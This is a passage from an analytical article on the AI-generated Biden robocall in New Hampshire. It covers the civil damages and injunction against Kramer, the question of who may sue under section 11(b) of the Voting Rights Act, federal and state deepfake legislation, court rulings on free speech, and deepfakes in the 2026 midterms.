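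Saint-Marc calculated each voter's damages by adding $500 under the TCPA to $1,000 under each of the two New Hampshire statutes, for a total of $2,500. All three laws allow a court to triple the award when the violation was knowing or wilful, so each voter received $7,500 and the three together received $22,500.

The damages totaled $22,500, with $18,000 awarded under the state statutes and $4,500 under the TCPA. The court awarded nothing additional for the Voting Rights Act claim or the use of AI, and the League received no damages.

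Saint-Marc relied on the findings in the FCC's forfeiture order as evidence that Kramer had acted knowingly. Kramer had contested neither those findings nor the civil suit.

His acquittal did not prevent the civil judgment. As Saint-Marc explained, the plaintiffs sued under different statutes and needed to show only that their claims were more likely true than not. The state laws on campaign calls also require proof of much less than the criminal charge of voter suppression does. A caller who fails to say who paid for a recorded message breaks RSA 664:14-a even if he does not want to keep anyone from voting and the election awards no delegates.

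### A narrower injunction

The plaintiffs also wanted an order forbidding Kramer to violate section 11(b), the TCPA or the two state statutes. Lawyers call this an "obey the law" injunction. Saint-Marc rejected it because federal court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so that a person can tell what would put him in contempt of court. She was especially cautious because Kramer had not taken part in the case. She also noted that the TCPA lets a court prohibit the particular violation behind a lawsuit but does not appear to authorise a general order against breaking the statute.

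She replaced the request with five specific prohibitions that apply throughout the United States. Kramer may not:

- run a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign that intimidates voters or tries to;
- use an automated dialling system for election calls carrying a recording "convincingly altered or manipulated" to misrepresent what someone said, without that person's consent;
- cause election calls to display false caller ID;
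- send recorded political messages without identifying their sponsor and who paid;
- knowingly misrepresent the origin of a campaign call.

The second prohibition is the only one that addresses deepfakes, and it may not cover a repeat of the New Hampshire calls. It uses the TCPA's definition of an automated dialling system, which the Supreme Court limited in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. But Voice Broadcasting dialled a list of likely Democratic voters that Kramer supplied. The other prohibitions would still apply if Kramer hid his identity or spoofed the number again.

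Nobody objected to the recommendations, and McAuliffe approved them on 20 November 2025. McAuliffe (2025), in *Order*, needed only a single page.

Kramer said he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email quoted by Insurance Journal, and he dismissed the lawsuit as a publicity stunt. The court had recorded his default more than nine months before the acquittal, which does not fit his explanation. The plaintiffs said they would consider further action if he did not pay. The voters already have a judgment that they can ask the court to enforce against his property, while the FCC still needs the Justice Department to win a trial before it can collect its $6 million.

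### Who may sue under section 11(b)

The League of Women Voters overstated what the court decided when it called the result a "critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections". Rulings by one federal trial judge do not bind other judges, and nobody argued Kramer's side when the court entered judgment. McAuliffe's March 2025 order is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies had contested the case and he explained his reasoning, but it decided only that the claims were plausible enough to proceed.

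The court also left open whether private citizens can sue under section 11(b). The Voting Rights Act expressly lets the US attorney general enforce the section but does not mention suits by voters. Under *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision, if a federal statute does not expressly allow private suits, people can sue under it only if Congress intended to create both a private right and a private remedy.

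The Coolidge Reagan Foundation argued in its brief that section 11(b) fails both parts of that test. The section tells people what they must not do, without stating that voters have a right. Elsewhere the Act lists the sections that secure rights, and that list includes section 11(a) but omits 11(b). Three months earlier, the Justice Department had argued in its statement of interest that a ban on intimidating "any person for voting" does give voters a right, and that the Supreme Court had allowed private suits under other parts of the Act that do not expressly provide for them. According to the foundation, those parts refer to a right to vote, and the decisions allowing the suits used a more generous test that the Court has since abandoned.

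The foundation has the stronger argument on the text, though the Justice Department could say in 2024 that nearly every court to consider whether private parties can sue under section 11 had sided with voters. Saint-Marc cited a federal court in Washington state that allowed such suits in 2023 and one in Alabama that rejected them in 2025. She also cited a 2025 decision by the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court, which covers seven Midwestern and Southern states. That case concerned a different section of the Act, but the judges wrote that Congress had intended the attorney general, not private parties, to enforce section 11 as well.

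Lingo had argued in its motion to dismiss that voters cannot sue under section 11(b), but the motion lapsed when the company settled. The other two companies had not raised this objection and Kramer was absent, so Saint-Marc assumed, without deciding, that the voters could sue. A future defendant can still raise it, and if it succeeds, only the federal government will be able to bring a section 11(b) case over a robocall like Kramer's. Voters could still sue under the TCPA and New Hampshire's two statutes, which expressly give them that right.

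## The campaign for election deepfake laws, 2024 to 2026

Senators were using Kramer's robocall to argue for new federal laws before prosecutors charged him in May 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal played it on 16 April at a hearing of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which he chaired. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, testified alongside the heads of three companies that sell voice-cloning or deepfake-detection software.

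In *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, Scanlan (2024) said that he, the attorney general and the governor had quickly told voters that the call was AI-generated and illegal, and that reporters covering the primary had spread the warning. He could not say whether the call had kept anyone home, but turnout set a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president seeking a second term.

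He called AI "only a tool" and wrote that a live impersonator could have achieved the same result, but he worried about how easy the recording had been to make. He wanted labels on AI-generated messages aimed at voters, fast responses to false ones and more resources for voter education. He did not ask Congress to pass any particular bill.

Under questioning from senators, Scanlan said national elections needed uniform rules backed by federal power, while local incidents should stay with state law enforcement, according to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025). When Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked where the criminal law had gaps, Scanlan replied that it would probably take New Hampshire's investigation and prosecution to find out.

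Blumenthal was less cautious and wrongly told Scanlan that there were "no Federal remedies". The FCC had sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter in February, and the League of Women Voters had sued under the Voting Rights Act in March.

### Bills in Congress

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, sponsored by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, was the bill most relevant to the robocall. It would ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates for federal office. It would probably have covered Biden even though he wasn't on New Hampshire's ballot, which had complicated the state's impersonation case. Blumenthal also promoted the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's rights in their own voice and likeness.

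Congress did not pass the Klobuchar–Hawley bill in 2024. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 31 March 2025, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) records no action after its referral to the Senate Rules Committee that day. A March 2026 tracker by the law firm Steptoe lists the NO FAKES Act as introduced but not passed. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reports that House Democrats planned to push for an election deepfake law in 2027 if they won back the House.

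Blumenthal also used the hearing to promote a much broader plan he had drawn up with Hawley, under which an independent body would license AI models before release and test them for safety, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. The robocall offers little support for licensing AI models in general, because Carpenter needed only an inexpensive voice-cloning service.

A narrower rule, requiring voice-cloning tools to check for the consent of the person imitated, would have fitted the case better. Blumenthal pointed out that most of these tools do not require consent. Zohaib Ahmed told senators that his company, Resemble AI, does check for it. A similar check at ElevenLabs could have stopped Carpenter from using its software to imitate Biden, though he might have found another tool. Ben Colman of Reality Defender, a detection company, raised the same problem with watermarks,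 the hidden marks that identify AI-generated media. He said people who intend harm will choose software that does not add them.

### Public Citizen and the Federal Election Commission

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen began seeking rules on election deepfakes before the robocall. It wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to apply an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. The commissioners split 3–3 in June 2023 on whether to invite public comment, so the group filed a second request three weeks later.

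The ban stops federal candidates and people working for them from falsely claiming to speak for a rival on a matter that damages the rival. Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) argued that a deepfake does this by putting words in the rival's mouth. The group proposed exempting deepfakes with a prominent AI label, because they would not deceive anyone.

The robocall gave this campaign a vivid example. Before the primary, Public Citizen issued *New Hampshire Deepfake of Biden Shows Danger of AI in Elections*, in which its president, Robert Weissman, said that "the political deepfake moment is here". He criticised the FEC for delay, called on Congress to act and welcomed the bills already moving through state legislatures.

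But the FEC rule he wanted would probably not have reached Kramer, because the ban applies only to candidates and people acting for them, and Kramer appears to have acted alone. The call's content did fit the ban, since the FEC had explained in 2002 that a "damaging" message is one intended to suppress votes for the person misrepresented.

On 19 September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule. It reasoned in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers AI, and that it would apply the law case by case. According to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the AAPC, the trade association for political consultants, the commissioners rejected a new rule 3–1, with two abstentions. They then voted 5–1 for non-binding guidance confirming that the ban extends to AI.

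Commissioners with very different views could support that guidance. The chairman, Sean Cooksey, thought AI regulations would exceed the agency's authority, require expertise it lacked and threaten free speech. In their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard welcomed the guidance as an important bipartisan step.

Public Citizen had wanted a binding regulation clarifying existing law but received a weaker form of clarification. It had already attacked the draft in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the FEC for focusing on prohibited conduct rather than the tool used.

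### The FCC's disclosure proposals

The FCC seemed more willing to regulate. In 2024 it proposed one rule requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices and a separate disclosure rule for political ads on television and radio. When Lingo settled that August, Weissman argued in Public Citizen's *FCC’s Enforcement Action Exemplifies How Agencies Should React to Deepfakes* that the settlement showed why the broadcast rule mattered.

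That argument is weak. Lingo had vouched for a false phone number, and a label on a television advertisement would not have prevented that. The proposal for calls was more relevant, but a caller who uses someone else's number to hide his identity is unlikely to disclose that the voice is fake.

Neither proposal appears to have become a binding rule before the 2026 midterms. Steptoe's March 2026 tracker still listed a bill to require disclosure in AI robocalls, which suggests that the FCC had not imposed that requirement. In October, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) described candidates turning to lawyers and the police over deepfakes that federal rules left unchecked.

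### New Hampshire's own laws

New Hampshire enacted two deepfake laws in the summer of 2024, but legislators had introduced both before the robocall. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1432* (2023) is dated 6 December 2023, and LegiPlex's *New Hampshire House Bill HB1596* (2024) gives 15 December 2023 as the other bill's introduction date.

HB 1596 forbids distributing a deceptive deepfake within 90 days of an election unless it carries an AI disclosure. Kramer's unlabelled call fell within that period. But according to the law firm Orrick's *New Hampshire* summary, the law covers a candidate, election official or party "on the state or local ballot", and Biden was not on the ballot. A lawyer for someone like Kramer could therefore object to the new law much as Kramer's defence objected to the old impersonation charge.

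The same phrase appears in Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, which also has a 90-day period and an exemption for labelled media. The similarity does not show who borrowed from whom. A state that copied the model without changing that phrase would have trouble applying its law to a fake of a write-in candidate, including the Biden robocall.

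HB 1596 lets the candidates and election officials depicted in a deepfake go to court, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. For the robocall, Biden would have had to bring the case himself. Neither the three voters who later won damages from Kramer nor Kathy Sullivan, whose number he used, could have sued on that basis, because the recording didn't depict them. A court order to stop distribution would also have come too late, because Voice Broadcasting placed all the calls in about an hour.

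The robocall may have influenced one part of the law. Scanlan told the Senate in April that the bill should protect election officials as well as candidates, and the final version did. He might have asked for that without the robocall, but this change is better evidence of the robocall's influence than the date the law passed.

The second law, the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1432* (2024), made fraudulent use of deepfakes a crime and created a right to sue over it. It also bars some offenders from registering as lobbyists. The criminal provision took effect in January 2025 and requires a purpose such as embarrassing, defaming or otherwise harming the person depicted. It covers cloned voices, and it applies whether or not the person depicted is on a ballot. But to convict Kramer under such a law, prosecutors would have to prove that he meant to harm Biden, and he could again reply that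 he meant to warn the country about AI.

### Which state laws followed the call

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight required disclosures. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned some deepfakes even if they were labeled.

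Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows that five states had passed election deepfake laws before the robocall: Texas and California in 2019, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan in 2023. Another 15 passed lasting laws later in 2024. Massachusetts also passed one that year, but it expired in February 2025. About a dozen more states followed in 2025 and 2026, depending on which laws count.

Most of these laws therefore came after the robocall, but states already had other reasons to pass them. A presidential election was approaching, and voice and image generators had become cheap. A month before the robocall, Bloomberg Law's *More States to Push Laws Banning AI Election Deepfakes in 2024* (2023) reported that at least seven states would consider restrictions in the coming year. Even after the robocall, dozens of bills failed in 2024, and Louisiana's governor vetoed two in June.

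The robocall gave supporters of deepfake laws an example that voters and legislators could understand at once. Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, wrote that it made fears about election deepfakes a reality for many people. It may have helped bills pass sooner or by wider margins, but the fact that they passed after the robocall does not show how many would have failed without it. The timing also does not prove Kramer's boast at his trial that he deserved credit for state regulation.

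The bans in Texas, Minnesota and Maryland differ in whether they would have covered Kramer's message. Texas's applies only to video, so it would not have covered an audio recording. Minnesota's covers unauthorised deepfakes of candidates made to injure them or influence an election, and would probably have covered the call. Maryland's, which took effect on 1 June 2026, also covers audio and does not require the person depicted to be a candidate. Prosecutors there would have to prove that the caller meant to influence voters' decisions or had a similar aim, and that he caused or intended harm to a voter.

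Louisiana adopted the disclosure rule that best fits the New Hampshire case. Its May 2026 law requires a campaign call that uses AI to reproduce a public figure's voice to disclose this at the beginning. The maximum fine is $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. By comparison, the FCC fined Kramer $2,000 a call under a law that does not mention AI.

Kramer would have broken Louisiana's rule, but he also ignored New Hampshire's existing requirement to say who paid for the message. Disclosure laws work better against campaigns that put their names on their advertisements and have a reputation to protect.

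### Free-speech rulings

California enacted AB 2839 in September 2024. It covered "materially deceptive" digital content from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, and let almost anyone who received the content sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in 2025. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) explains that the court objected to the law's reach over parody and satire, and thought answering false speech with more speech would restrict expression less.

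The 2024 order left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures on altered audio-only recordings, the part of the law most relevant to robocalls. The judge later struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He found that it conflicted with section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

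A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, but a federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025. Curi and Deehan list it among the laws in effect in June 2026.

State laws could also face federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and dozens of election deepfake laws were still in place in October 2026.

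According to Powers Gardner and Cleland, the California court suggested that a narrow ban on false statements about voting procedures could survive. Kramer's "save your vote" line comes close to that category, and it would be just as misleading in anyone's voice. It is harder for states to ban a deepfake that only misstates a candidate's opinions, because courts give political speech the strongest protection.

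### Punishing the tool or the deception

Powers Gardner and Cleland published their article on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections. They argue that an act lawful without AI should generally stay lawful with it, and that using AI should never excuse an unlawful act. They warn that a narrow definition of AI lets people switch to another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. They would ban specific kinds of deception, such as false voting instructions and impersonation of candidates, and require proof that the person knew the message was false and intended to deceive voters or keep them from voting.

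They cite Kramer's case in support, and his acquittal does not undermine their argument. New Hampshire could fix its impersonation law without mentioning AI by covering anyone who arranges a call that falsely claims to come from a real person, whether or not that person is on the ballot. The law would then also cover calls voiced by a hired impressionist.

Public Citizen made the best argument for going beyond existing law when New Hampshire announced the charges. In *NH Deepfake Indictment Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, Weissman accepted that state law covered Kramer's conduct because he was trying to deter people from voting. But he argued that most political deepfakes misrepresent candidates without trying to deter voting, and so break no existing law. This is a real gap, and Powers Gardner and Cleland agree that many political lies are legal. However, the robocall is a poor example of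 it, because existing law already covered Kramer's message.

### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

The midterms provided better examples. In August Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, posted an AI-generated video of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, saying she wanted to take advantage of "as much corruption as possible". Cooke's lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, and Walker reports that Van Orden responded with an AI-generated duck shouting "cease and desist".

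Van Orden had posted that video under his own name, so nobody had to trace it. He had not spoofed a number or told anyone not to vote, so the laws the FCC used against Kramer did not apply. They also did not apply in Massachusetts when a Republican rival of Governor Maura Healey ran an Instagram advertisement featuring a clone of her voice. Carpenter had used the same technique, but the TCPA does not cover Instagram posts, and the state had no election deepfake law in force.

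In an early test of Texas's ban, Vikki Goodwin, a Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. Patrick's campaign had run advertisements showing a fake Goodwin at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". A spokesperson called it obvious parody, and the campaign later removed the advertisements. The two sides also disagreed over timing. The ban applies within 30 days of an election, and Goodwin counted back from the start of early voting.

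By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political advertisements in the 2026 campaign that were made or enhanced with AI. Spending on them totaled nearly $80 million, and about seven in ten had no AI disclosure. According to the Kansas Press Association article, the count includes harmless uses and does not show how many advertisements broke a law.

Labels may not fully solve the problem. The same article describes a 2025 study in which 7,579 Americans viewed misleading AI-generated images. Labels made people less likely to believe the claims, but simply identifying an image as AI-generated did little to change their willingness to share or otherwise engage with it. An attack can still work on people who know the image is fake.

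Officials can also correct false information without waiting for a court. Route Fifty's *Election laws fighting AI deepfakes need to be targeted and adaptable* (2024) reports that NewDEAL Forum, a centre-left policy group, drew this lesson from New Hampshire, where the state responded within a day. Maryland now requires its top election administrator to correct misinformation about voting when it is credibly reported.

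The New Hampshire fake was unusually likely to attract attention, however, because it imitated the president and national reporters were already in the state. Blumenthal warned at the 2024 hearing that a deepfake in a city council race might not get such attention, especially where the local newspaper had closed.
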